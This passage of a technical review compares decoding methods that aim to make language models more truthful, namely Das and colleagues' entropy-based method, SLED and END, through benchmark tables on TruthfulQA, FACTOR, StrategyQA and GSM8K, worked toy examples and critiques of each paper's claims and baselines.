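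So the user has to specify which benchmark the method is being used on. Choosing the maximum rule for TruthfulQA by mistake lowers LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 36.1 to 30.2, which is below DoLa's score. The range of candidate layers also depends on the dataset, as in DoLa. For GSM8K and StrategyQA, Das and colleagues chose the lowest range and the maximum rule by validating on a tenth of GSM8K. Someone running a chatbot that receives all kinds of questions would not know which benchmark to specify.

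The method doesn't free itself from the last layer entirely, either. The candidate filter still uses the last layer's probabilities, before extrapolation. (The printed formula has its inequality the wrong way round and would admit only improbable tokens, but the text makes the intention clear.)

The filter may also influence the multiple-choice scores directly. On TruthfulQA and FACTOR, Das and colleagues gave tokens that fail the filter a score of −1000 instead of minus infinity. The tokens in a reference answer are fixed, and some may well fail. If the scores are summed over an answer in the usual way, most comparisons would depend on how many tokens failed rather than on the contrast. How often this happened depends on how strict the filter was.

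### What each part contributes

Das and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using LLaMA-7B:

| Version | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Extrapolation without contrast | 26.8 | 48.4 | 23.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| DoLa with extrapolation | 34.3 | 62.8 | 33.6 |
| Full method | 36.1 | 63.7 | 37.0 |
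| Full method without extrapolation | 32.7 | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| Full method, all tokens extrapolated | 30.5 | 54.4 | 29.5 |
| Full method, maximum entropy | 30.2 | 58.1 | 30.5 |
| Full method, random contrast layer | 29.3 | 56.7 | 27.4 |
| Full method, embedding layer as contrast | 31.3 | 61.2 | 29.8 |

Most of the gain over ordinary decoding comes from contrast, which DoLa already used. Extrapolation alone raises MC1 by only 1.2 points, or about ten questions. It adds 2.1 points to DoLa and 3.4 to the version that chooses its layer by entropy. These gains are moderate, and on MC2 the full method and DoLa are level.

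The evidence for choosing the layer by entropy is weaker. Without extrapolation, it beats DoLa by 0.5 points on MC1, or about four questions, but loses by 1.4 on MC2 and 1.9 on MC3. With extrapolation, it adds 1.8 points on MC1 and 3.4 on MC3. The two parts may work best together, but these results come from one small model on one benchmark, and DoLa's reliance on the last layer doesn't seem to have hurt it much here.

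Extrapolating all tokens scores 30.5 on MC1, worse than not extrapolating at all. Das and colleagues conclude that the method should extrapolate only tokens with a consistent trend. They describe the all-token version as lacking the monotonicity test, but elsewhere they use "100% token extrapolation" for a version that extrapolates at every position in the text. It is therefore unclear whether the test in step 3 or the trigger in step 1 does more to prevent the drop in score.

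### Larger models and other benchmarks

Each cell gives the percentage under ordinary decoding, then DoLa, then the full method. The FACTOR column covers only the Wikipedia passages.

| Model | MC1 | Truthful and informative | FACTOR | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 / 32.2 / 36.1 | 26.9 / 40.8 / 42.2 | 58.6 / 62.2 / 63.1 | 60.1 / 64.1 / 64.8 | 10.8 / 10.5 / 11.0 |
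| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 / 28.9 / 32.1 | 32.4 / 44.6 / 47.0 | 62.6 / 66.2 / 66.7 | 66.6 / 67.6 / 68.6 | 16.7 / 18.0 / 19.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 / 30.5 / 29.9 | 31.7 / 49.1 / 50.3 | 69.5 / 70.3 / 70.8 | 69.9 / 72.1 / 74.3 | 33.8 / 35.5 / 38.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 / 31.1 / 32.4 | 34.8 / 49.2 / 51.4 | 71.3 / 72.4 / 72.7 | 70.5 / 72.9 / 73.2 | 51.2 / 54.0 / 54.6 |

The 33B model is the exception on MC1. DoLa already lowered its score, and the new method lowers it further, to 1.8 points below ordinary decoding. Contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the small model scored 33.0. Das and colleagues nevertheless report significant improvements at all four sizes. The 33B model's MC3 score rose from 24.2 under ordinary decoding to 35.2 with the new method. The method must therefore have moved other true answers above the false ones while sometimes lowering the rank of the designated best answer.

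In the open-ended test, the method beat DoLa at every size, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Unlike Activation Decoding, it did not improve by refusing less. On LLaMA-65B, the share of true answers rose from 54.3 per cent under DoLa to 60.1, while refusals rose from 4.8 to 7.8 per cent. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 2.2 points. In one of the paper's examples, the 33B model was asked which city has the most miserable weather all the time. It answered Seattle with DoLa and "I have no comment" with the new method.

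According to the abstract, the method wins "by large margins" on several datasets. The gains over DoLa are 0.3 to 0.9 points on FACTOR, 0.3 to 2.2 on StrategyQA and 0.5 to 2.9 on GSM8K, so "large margins" fits a comparison with ordinary decoding better than one with DoLa. The 33B model has the largest gains on both reasoning benchmarks, so its poor MC1 result is hard to attribute to a weakness of the model.

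Extrapolation probably accounts for little of the improvement outside TruthfulQA. When Das and colleagues varied the trigger threshold, scores were highest with more extrapolation on TruthfulQA and with less on StrategyQA. They suggest that earlier layers already determine the model's StrategyQA answers, and that extrapolating the many non-factual words in a chain of reasoning is harmful. On FACTOR with LLaMA-13B, fewer than 1% of tokens triggered extrapolation, so the half-point gain over DoLa may come more from the choice of contrast layer, or from chance. The paper has no ablation on FACTOR to test this.

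## November 2024: SLED pools the evidence of all earlier layers

Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) uses every layer, whereas DoLa compares the last layer with one earlier layer and Das and colleagues fitted lines to ten layers. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), at Duke University and Google Research, introduced the method in *SLED* at the NeurIPS conference. For each earlier layer, SLED takes the change in the logits between that layer and the last one and estimates which token the change favours. It averages these estimates into a single latent distribution, then moves the final logits a limited distance towards it.

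### Reading the change across layers as a gradient

Training adjusts a language model so that the last layer's prediction moves closer to the training text. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a target distribution *P* and a prediction *Q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the target puts all its probability on one token *i*, the sum reduces to −log *Q*(*i*), which is small when the model gives that token a high probability. The gradient of this quantity tells us how it responds to each logit. For the prediction *P*<sub>n</sub> of layer *n*, the gradient is

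$$\nabla_{\mathrm{logits}_n}\mathrm{KL}(e_i,P_n)=\frac{P_n-e_i}{\tau}$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is a list with a 1 for token *i* and a 0 for every other token, and τ is the temperature, which divides all logits before the softmax. The gradient is positive for every wrong token and negative for the right one, so subtracting it in gradient descent lowers the wrong tokens' logits and raises the right one's.

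The central step of the derivation is an analogy between gradient descent and moving from an earlier layer to a later one. Training pushes the last layer's prediction directly towards the data, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to be closer to the truth than an early layer's. If it is, the change from layer *n* to the last layer should point in roughly the same direction as a gradient descent step. SLED therefore treats the difference logits<sub>n</sub> − logits<sub>N</sub> as an approximate gradient at layer *n*. It then finds the tokens that would produce a gradient in this direction if they were the true next token.

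Two checks support the analogy. On 200 true claims from FACTOR, the last layer of three LLaMA-2 models had a lower divergence from the actual text than any earlier layer. Zhang and colleagues also collected 10,000 pairs of logit changes and true gradients for each of several models and computed their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Most values were positive. They conclude that the directions are "very close", but a positive value only means the angle is less than 90 degrees.

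Both checks also cover the tokens of true text in general, and the model presumably predicts most of those well. SLED is meant to help when the last layer ranks a wrong token first, and in those cases the change across layers may point away from the truth. So the derivation gives a reason to trust the direction of that change on average, but SLED still relies on the same assumption as DoLa.

### The three phases

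In the first phase, SLED scores each candidate token *i* at each earlier layer *n*:

$$\bar m_i^{(n)}=\max\!\big(\mathrm{CosSim}(\mathrm{logits}_n-\mathrm{logits}_N,\;P_n-e_i),\,0\big)\qquad m_i^{(n)}=\big(\bar m_i^{(n)}\big)^2$$

Clipping at zero discards tokens whose gradient points the other way. Squaring widens the relative differences between the rest, so similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.16 and 0.04. Zhang and colleagues kept a share for every token with a positive similarity, rather than only the best token at each layer, because such soft targets tolerate noise better in other areas of machine learning.

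The second phase adds up the scores over layers and normalises them, which gives the latent distribution:

$$m_i=\frac{\sum_n m_i^{(n)}}{\sum_n\sum_j m_j^{(n)}}$$

A layer with larger similarities automatically counts for more, so nobody has to set the layer weights by hand.

The third phase takes one gradient step on the final logits. With ℓ<sub>i</sub> for a token's final logit and *p*<sub>i</sub> for its final probability, the new logit is

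$$\tilde\ell_i=\ell_i-\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\,(p_i-m_i)$$

A token's logit rises if the token's share of the latent distribution is larger than its current probability and falls if the share is smaller. The step size α, called the "evolution rate", is unrelated to the α in DoLa's candidate filter.

A second setting, the "evolution scale" *k*, limits the calculation to the *k* tokens with the highest final logits, because the computation needed to compare all tokens grows with the square of the vocabulary size. Every other token gets a very low logit, such as −1000, so the evolution scale also acts as a filter, like DoLa's but based on rank instead of probability.

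### British Columbia again

The table shows how the phases work together in the invented three-token model from the DoLa example, with layers 30 and 31 as the earlier layers and τ set to 1.

| | Vancouver | Victoria | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in logit, layer 30 to 32 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Rise in logit, layer 31 to 32 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Cosine similarity at layer 30 | −0.20 | 0.44 | −0.53 |
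| Cosine similarity at layer 31 | −0.35 | 0.39 | −0.65 |
| Latent distribution (*m*) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final probability (*p*) | 0.548 | 0.449 | 0.004 |
| Final logit | 6.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| New logit with α = 1 | 5.45 | 6.35 | 1.00 |

Only Victoria has a positive similarity at either layer, so it gets all the probability in the latent distribution. Each unit of α then lowers Vancouver's logit by 0.55 and raises Victoria's by 0.55. Vancouver's logit was 0.2 higher, so the answer changes to Victoria once α exceeds about 0.18. With α = 1, Victoria gets 71 per cent of the probability, compared with 86 per cent under DoLa.

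SLED also shares DoLa's failure on the question about the largest city, where any α above 0.18 would make the answer wrong.

### Why this is not an average of the layers' predictions

SLED picks Victoria even though Vancouver leads at layers 30, 31 and 32 and would therefore lead in any weighted average of those layers' predictions. This result conflicts with the natural reading of how Rashtchian and Juan, two of SLED's inventors, described the method to a general audience in 2025. They said it takes "a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers", which suggests that each layer contributes its own prediction.

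The distributions that SLED averages are the estimates from the first phase, and these depend on how the logits changed. Write *r*<sub>j</sub> for the rise in token *j*'s logit from layer *n* to the last layer. The numerator of the cosine similarity then works out to

$$(\mathrm{logits}_n-\mathrm{logits}_N)\cdot(P_n-e_i)=r_i-\sum_j P_n(j)\,r_j$$

The similarity is positive exactly when the token's logit rose by more than the average rise, where the average weights each token by its probability at layer *n*. At layer 30 that average is 1.12, so Victoria's rise of 2.8 is above average and Vancouver's rise of 1.0 is just below. A token can therefore rank first in every layer and still get no share of the latent distribution. SLED is similar to DoLa in this respect, but it compares the final layer with every earlier layer instead of just one.

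The same correction applies to the method's worked arithmetic problems. In the 2024 version, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. LLaMA-2-7B-chat writes "5 x $10 = $50", omitting the overtime rate, and answers $450. Where the model writes "=", the estimates derived from layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26 all favour "x". Only the estimate from layer 31 favours "=", as the last layer does. Choosing "x" leads to the factor 1.2 and the correct answer, $460.

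Rashtchian and Juan describe a similar case involving a shop discount and attribute the correction to intermediate layers that "actually predict" the multiplication sign. The 2024 figure doesn't show this for Eliza's problem, because it lists the tokens favoured by the logit changes, not the layers' own top predictions. Layer 1 is also unlikely to have worked out overtime pay. Readouts from such low layers are unreliable, so a token's rise from layer 1 may depend largely on an arbitrary starting score, and a token that starts low has an advantage.

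### How far the correction can go

The update changes the gap between the logits of two tokens *i* and *j* by

$$-\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\big[(p_i-p_j)-(m_i-m_j)\big]$$

Both differences in the bracket lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between any two of the *k* candidates changes by at most 2α/τ. With τ = 1, the odds between two tokens change by at most 22 per cent when α = 0.1 and by at most a factor of 55 when α = 2.

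DoLa's contrast has no such bound, because the log-probability it subtracts can be arbitrarily negative. A premature-layer probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to a token's score. Zhang and colleagues think the difference matters because the latent distribution is only an estimate, and they want to keep the final logits, which training has fitted to real data.

Despite the bound, SLED can be less cautious than DoLa. DoLa's candidate filter prevents any change when the top token holds more than about 91 per cent of the final probability, and SLED has no equivalent rule. Suppose two tokens share all the final probability and the latent distribution puts all its weight on the less likely one. With τ = 1 and α = 2, SLED can then replace a top token that holds up to about 98 per cent of the final probability. The limit falls to about 84 per cent with α = 1 and about 53 per cent with α = 0.1.

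Very large steps also penalise tokens simply for being probable, because as α grows, the ranking approaches that of *m*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub> rather than that of *m*<sub>i</sub> alone. Accuracy on FACTOR fell sharply at α = 10.

### Results on LLaMA 2

The main tests used LLaMA 2, a 2023 model family that newer ones have long replaced, so the scores are of historical interest. Each cell lists the percentages for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order.

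| Model | FACTOR | True | Truthful and informative | Refusals | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.2 / 62.5 / 67.3 | 32.8 / 35.7 / 55.8 | 24.0 / 32.3 / 52.9 | 8.5 / 2.6 / 0.1 | 61.0 / 60.6 / 61.3 |
| 7B chat | 56.8 / 56.7 / 64.7 | 59.2 / 58.0 / 67.1 | 38.7 / 45.8 / 55.7 | 17.5 / 13.1 / 11.0 | 63.7 / 64.3 / 64.7 |
| 13B | 63.7 / 57.1 / 70.9 | 31.2 / 37.6 / 38.3 | 23.3 / 30.1 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 7.5 / 5.0 | 66.1 / 65.6 / 66.8 |
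| 13B chat | 62.1 / 58.1 / 67.5 | 60.3 / 60.2 / 63.7 | 47.1 / 51.2 / 58.9 | 13.6 / 9.7 / 5.3 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 70.0 |
| 70B | 72.8 / 61.9 / 77.5 | 55.5 / 61.0 / 59.2 | 18.5 / 32.1 / 43.7 | 36.7 / 17.7 / 13.1 | 75.2 / 73.5 / 75.2 |
| 70B chat | 69.1 / 58.3 / 74.0 | 49.6 / 61.4 / 62.6 | 31.3 / 39.9 / 47.7 | 29.1 / 21.3 / 15.0 | 77.3 / 74.4 / 77.4 |

On LLaMA-2-7B, SLED raised FACTOR accuracy from 58.15 to 67.27 per cent, the truthful-and-informative score from 23.99 to 52.87, and the GSM8K score from 14.03 to 15.01. Results for the other models are similar, with large gains in open-ended answers, moderate gains on FACTOR, and gains of at most one point on the two reasoning benchmarks. The abstract's claim of "up to 20%" over existing methods corresponds to the 20.6-percentage-point gap between SLED and DoLa on the 7B model's open-ended score.

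In the open-ended tests, SLED raised the share of true answers over greedy decoding at every model size, whereas Activation Decoding's gains came with fewer true answers on the larger models. On the 7B base model, SLED raised the share by 23 points and almost eliminated refusals. On the 70B base model, the share rose by only 3.8 points while refusals fell by 23.6 points, so most of the gain there came from answering more often. DoLa produced more true answers than SLED on that model.

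SLED's truthful-and-informative scores on the three chat models are within 1.5 points of the scores Chen and colleagues had measured under plain greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues' own greedy scores are 10 to 17 points below Chen and colleagues'. (Wu and colleagues' later greedy score for the 7B chat model, from a different judge, is close to Zhang and colleagues'.) The prompts or the judges probably differed between the groups. Comparisons within one set-up are still informative, but changing the set-up can evidently affect scores as much as changing the decoding method.

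The multiple-choice results raise another question of scoring. Zhang and colleagues left out the final softmax for ordinary decoding as well as for DoLa, which is fairer than Chuang and colleagues' comparison. The change also shows how much this detail matters. On LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary decoding scores 43.4 on MC2 with the softmax and 59.4 without it, so most of DoLa's apparent gain on this measure disappears. The effect on MC1 is smaller and varies with the model:

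| MC1 | Ordinary, with softmax | Ordinary, without softmax | DoLa | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28.4 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 34.2 |
| 7B chat | 33.7 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| 13B | 29.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 | 34.2 |
| 13B chat | 35.4 | 36.5 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| 70B | 37.7 | 33.7 | 26.9 | 35.1 |
| 70B chat | 37.3 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 38.3 |

SLED scores 0.5 to 2.3 points higher on MC1 than ordinary decoding without the softmax, a gain of about 4 to 19 questions. For the 70B base model, though, leaving out the softmax lowers the score of ordinary decoding by 4 points. SLED recovers only part of that loss, so it scores below ordinary decoding with the softmax.

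### LLaMA 3, Mixtral and Gemma

Zhang and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice tests on eight other models. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. "IT" marks models tuned to follow instructions. Each cell again gives the results for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED.

| Model | FACTOR | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 64.3 / 68.0 / 68.7 | 33.8 / 33.3 / 35.1 |
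| LLaMA-3-8B-IT | 59.5 / 61.1 / 67.2 | 38.9 / 35.9 / 42.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 78.7 / 77.6 / 80.8 | 35.6 / 33.3 / 37.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-IT | 74.0 / 71.5 / 76.9 | 44.8 / 38.4 / 48.4 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 71.4 / 58.3 / 74.9 | 35.1 / 32.4 / 35.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B-IT | 70.5 / 56.2 / 75.6 | 37.9 / 32.2 / 41.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 50.9 / 32.9 / 57.1 | 23.4 / 26.1 / 25.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 60.4 / 36.1 / 65.6 | 31.6 / 25.2 / 32.3 |

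SLED improved on greedy decoding in every row, by 2.1 to 7.7 points on FACTOR and 0.7 to 3.8 on MC1. This is good evidence that the gain on these two measures isn't specific to LLaMA 2. MC3 was less consistent and fell slightly on three of the eight models. Zhang and colleagues didn't give these models open-ended questions, so they didn't test whether the large open-ended gains also occur here.

### Where the FACTOR gain comes from

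The tests of the two settings, on a subset of FACTOR, suggest an explanation for the FACTOR results that has little to do with the latent distribution. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-7B, on which greedy decoding got 52 and DoLa 58:

| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| *k* = 10 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
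| *k* = 20 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 51.5 |
| *k* = 50 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 57.5 | 41.5 |

With α = 0.01, the update can change the odds between two tokens by at most 2 per cent unless τ is far below 1, which is close to no correction. Yet accuracy with this α and *k* = 20 is 66.5, which is 14.5 points above greedy decoding and only 1.5 below the best setting in the grid. For the 7B chat model, α = 0.01 ties with the best setting at 72.5, compared with 64 under greedy decoding.

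At such a small step, the only part of SLED that still matters is the cut to the top *k* tokens. As with Das and colleagues' filter, the comparison between a true and a false sentence then depends mostly on how many words of each fall outside the top *k*. This seems to detect a small false edit better than the usual log-probability does, perhaps because it ignores how the probabilities of ordinary words vary, but it uses no information from the earlier layers. The cut may also affect the TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores. It can't explain the open-ended gains, because greedy decoding never picks a token outside the top *k*.

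All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they come from a subset of only about 200 passages, and the greedy baseline may have differed from SLED in some other detail of scoring. The published grids for the 13B base and chat models are also identical in all 24 cells, so one of them is probably a copying error. A run of ordinary decoding with only the cut added would show whether the cut explains the difference, but the paper doesn't include one.

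The ablations fit this explanation. In one, Zhang and colleagues used the latent distribution directly as the model's output. In the other, they skipped the cosine similarities, scaled the raw logit differences to lie between −1 and 1, and averaged them over layers. On the 7B chat model, these versions scored 63.6 and 62.7 on FACTOR, compared with 65.2 for SLED and 56.8 for greedy decoding. Quite different corrections gave similar results, as one would expect if they shared the cut and it accounted for most of the improvement.

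The versions differ more clearly on TruthfulQA. The latent distribution alone lowered MC1 from 35.6 to 25.2, while full SLED raised it to 37.1. This supports keeping the original logits and adjusting them only moderately. The version that averages the differences scored 33.7 on MC1 with the 7B chat model and 37.3 with the 13B, where SLED scored 37.1. On MC2, it trailed SLED by 19 to 24 points.

### Combining SLED with other methods

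SLED changes only the final logits, so it can run on top of other methods. Zhang and colleagues tested it with Activation Decoding, the original contrastive decoding with a large and a small model, and two methods that need training. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts the activations of some attention heads in directions learned from labelled examples. Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD) subtracts the predictions of a copy of the model fine-tuned to make false statements.

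Adding SLED to ITI raised the MC1 score of the 7B chat model from 36.6 to 43.3, well above the score of either method alone. ICD alone already scored 46.3, and adding SLED raised that to 46.9 and the MC2 score by 3 points.

Adding SLED to contrastive decoding or Activation Decoding usually raised that method's MC1 score, but the combination never beat SLED alone. On the 13B chat model, for example, adding SLED raised contrastive decoding from 28.2 to 36.5, but SLED alone scored 37.1. On the same model, adding SLED lowered Activation Decoding from 36.8 to 36.4, although Zhang and colleagues write that the combination surpasses Activation Decoding on all four models. The results support ITI as a complement to SLED but give no reason to combine SLED with Activation Decoding.

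### Was DoLa a fair baseline?

In the main tests, both SLED and DoLa could use all earlier layers, as SLED is meant to. DoLa's inventors instead use validation data to select a range of candidate layers, and Zhang and colleagues note that DoLa performs worse when the range covers the whole network. They call this a fundamental flaw of DoLa and confirm it on a tenth of GSM8K, where SLED did best with all layers and worked even with a single one. Their criticism is reasonable as a point about convenience, since a method that needs no choice of layers is easier to use. But their main tables therefore compare SLED with DoLa in a setting they knew was bad for DoLa.

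An appendix contains results for DoLa with selected layers, which Yung-Sung Chuang, DoLa's first author, supplied. On GSM8K they change the picture:

| GSM8K | Greedy | DoLa, all layers | DoLa, selected layers | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14.03 | 14.71 | 14.63 | 15.01 |
| 7B chat | 21.08 | 21.00 | 20.55 | 21.15 |
| 13B | 28.66 | 18.88 | 28.81 | 29.34 |
| 13B chat | 36.47 | 34.57 | 35.79 | 36.54 |
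| 70B | 56.33 | 43.37 | 56.94 | 57.09 |
| 70B chat | 54.59 | 49.05 | 54.44 | 54.81 |

SLED's lead on the 13B base model falls from 10.5 points to 0.5, and on the 70B base model from 13.7 to 0.2. On StrategyQA its largest lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6. SLED remains ahead in all twelve comparisons on the two benchmarks, by at most 0.8 points, so it may have a small real advantage. Neither method clearly beats greedy decoding on GSM8K.

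On TruthfulQA's MC1, selecting the layers didn't help DoLa, so SLED's advantage of 3 to 8 points stands. The appendix has no such results for FACTOR or for open-ended answers. DoLa's FACTOR scores in the main tables are probably too low. They are up to 11 points below greedy decoding on the LLaMA 2 models and 24 points below it on Gemma-7B. Chuang and colleagues, however, used only the lowest layers for FACTOR and had found small gains on all four sizes of the first LLaMA. To deal with this problem, He and colleagues later reported DoLa's scores separately for the lower and upper halves of the network.

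Zhang and colleagues did give both methods the same restricted set of lower layers in another test, which used three question-answering datasets. The table shows the exact-match scores.

| Model and dataset | Greedy | DoLa | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat, HotpotQA | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| 7B chat, Natural Questions | 21.8 | 23.5 | 24.4 |
| 7B chat, TriviaQA | 44.4 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| 13B chat, HotpotQA | 23.8 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
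| 13B chat, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| 13B chat, TriviaQA | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

SLED leads in every row, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. The greedy scores are identical to those Chen and colleagues report, so their figures for Activation Decoding should be comparable. Those figures are higher than SLED's in four of the six rows. Chen and colleagues also report 34.6 for DoLa on Natural Questions with the 13B model, which would erase SLED's lead there.

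The main tests may also have disadvantaged DoLa because Zhang and colleagues switched off its penalty on repeated tokens for the reasoning tasks. They then varied the penalty for LLaMA-2-13B on StrategyQA. A penalty of 1 means no penalty, and Repetition-4 measures repeated phrases.

| Repetition penalty | 1 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, accuracy | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 66.6 |
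| SLED, accuracy | 66.8 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 54.8 |
| DoLa, Repetition-4 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| SLED, Repetition-4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

SLED produces less repetition than DoLa at every setting, and its best accuracy is 2.2 points above DoLa's best, so the missing penalty doesn't explain its lead here. However, SLED's accuracy is more sensitive to the penalty and falls below DoLa's at values of 1.1 and above. Less repetition also doesn't imply better reasoning. When the model was asked whether one can see the moon in Wembley Arena, its output with DoLa repeatedly stated that the moon is in the sky and the arena is on Earth. With SLED, its answer was no, supposedly because London is in the Northern Hemisphere and the moon is in the Southern.

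On open-ended TruthfulQA, where SLED's claimed gains are largest, DoLa scored higher than SLED in the fairer comparison, which a different group ran. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricted both methods to a selected half of the layers, and DoLa's truthful-and-informative score was 7 to 14 points higher on Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Mistral and Gemma 2.

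## February 2025: entropy of a token's probability across layers

DoLa and SLED both favour tokens whose logits rise with depth. END (cross-layer Entropy eNhanced Decoding) instead favours tokens whose probability is concentrated in a few layers. Wu and colleagues described it in a February 2025 preprint, which was published in the Findings of NAACL that April. END uses the same adjustment formula as Activation Decoding, but computes the entropy over layers instead of over positions in the prompt.

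DoLa contrasts every candidate token with the same premature layer, but the probabilities of different tokens may start to rise at different depths. A layer that captures the rise of one candidate can therefore miss the rise of another. To address this, END follows each candidate separately over a range of layers.

### The observation behind it

The published evidence comes from LLaMA-2-7B answering one question, about who started the 1911 Revolution. Wu and colleagues first compared each layer's prediction with the last layer's for every token of the answer. As in the DoLa paper, the predictions for names and dates kept changing until the upper layers. Wu and colleagues then looked at 13 candidates for the answer's first token, and concluded that the probabilities of names such as "Sun", "Li" and "Chen" rise sharply from low values across the layers, while those of other tokens rise more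 gently.

They seem to have identified the factual tokens simply by noticing which ones were names. They used no labelled data for this, and they acknowledge that they have no clear definition of a factual token. The figure's caption calls its values probabilities, but they run from −0.37 to 12, so they must be logits. Here are five of the candidates:

| | Layer 16 | Layer 28 | Layer 30 | Rise from 16 to 30 |
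|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | −0.19 | 9.7 | 12 | 12.2 |
| Ma | 0.02 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Chen | −0.15 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| The | 1.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| There | 1.2 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

"Sun", the correct answer, stands out. But "The" rose more than every other name shown, and it rose faster than "Sun" over the last two layers shown. Most of the names are also wrong answers. Even if names generally rise more sharply than function words, this wouldn't help the model choose between two names.

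### From probabilities to an adjusted score

For each candidate token *v*, END reads the probability at every layer in a chosen set *L* and divides by the sum, so that the values add up to 1. It then takes the entropy of the result:

$$q_l(v)=\frac{P_l(v)}{\sum_{i\in L}P_i(v)}\qquad E(v)=-\sum_{l\in L}q_l(v)\log q_l(v)$$

The last step adjusts the final-layer probability as Activation Decoding does:

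$$P_{\mathrm{final}}(v)\propto e^{-\lambda E(v)}P_N(v)$$

The paper prints the entropy formula without its minus sign. Taken literally, the formula would reverse the method, giving the lowest possible value and the largest boost to a token with the same probability at all layers. According to the text, a low value marks a sharp distribution and a factual token, so the missing sign is almost certainly a misprint. The paper gives an address for its code, which ought to show the sign actually used, but according to *PruneCD* there was no public code in 2025.

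Wu and colleagues divide the layers into ranges and choose one by validation, as DoLa does. According to *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026), DoLa divides a 32-layer model into layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, and considers only the even-numbered layers in each range. If END does the same, its upper range would contain eight layers, although a diagram of the method also includes layer 32.

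The other two settings are the candidate filter's threshold α, which ranges from 0.001 to 0.1, and the strength λ. Wu and colleagues set λ between 1 and 3 for open-ended answers and between 0.25 and 0.5 for multiple choice and question answering. They tuned the exact values on each benchmark.

These settings allow much larger corrections than the formulas of Activation Decoding do. With *n* layers, the entropy lies between 0 and log *n*, so END can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of up to *n*<sup>λ</sup>. For eight layers, this factor is 2.8 at λ = 0.5 and 512 at λ = 3.

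### The capital of British Columbia

In the invented example, the probabilities at layers 30 to 32 give the following shares and entropies. The highest possible entropy with three layers is log 3 = 1.10.

| | Share at layer 30 | Share at layer 31 | Share at layer 32 | Cross-layer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.259 | 1.08 |
| Victoria | 0.138 | 0.320 | 0.542 | 0.97 |
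| Toronto | 0.713 | 0.224 | 0.063 | 0.75 |

Victoria has a lower entropy than Vancouver, so the adjustment favours it. But the difference is only 0.11, and Vancouver's final probability is 22 per cent higher, so Victoria overtakes it only once λ exceeds about 1.76. That is within the range used for open-ended answers, but at the values used for question answering END would still output Vancouver. A longer range of layers might separate the two cities' entropies more clearly.

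### What the entropy ignores

Toronto is the least plausible of the three cities, but it has the lowest entropy because the calculation ignores both the size of the probabilities and the order of the layers. Normalisation removes the size, so a token that never exceeds 5 per cent can have as low an entropy as one that reaches 50 per cent. A token with Victoria's three probabilities in reverse order, falling from 0.449 to 0.114, would have the same entropy as Victoria.

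END guards against both problems mainly by multiplying each token's factor by its final probability. At λ = 3, Toronto's factor is 1.9 times as large as Victoria's, but its final probability is about 120 times smaller. The candidate filter can also help, depending on the threshold. Toronto's final probability is 0.7 per cent of Vancouver's, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01 exclude it, but a threshold of 0.001 does not.

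It also helps that no probability can exceed 1. A token that ends at 45 per cent can have fallen steadily by a factor of at most 2.2, which leaves its entropy fairly high, but it could have risen from one in a million. So a steady fall can produce very low entropy only if the token ends with a low probability, and the multiplication then greatly reduces its score.

The filter may not work as it does in DoLa, though. Wu and colleagues write that they adjust only the tokens that pass and "retain the original logits for others". If this is literal, the excluded tokens are not penalized. At λ = 3 and with eight layers, a candidate with a flat trajectory would keep 1/512 of its probability, so a token just below a threshold of 0.1, which keeps all of its probability, would easily overtake it. The actual implementation presumably prevents this.

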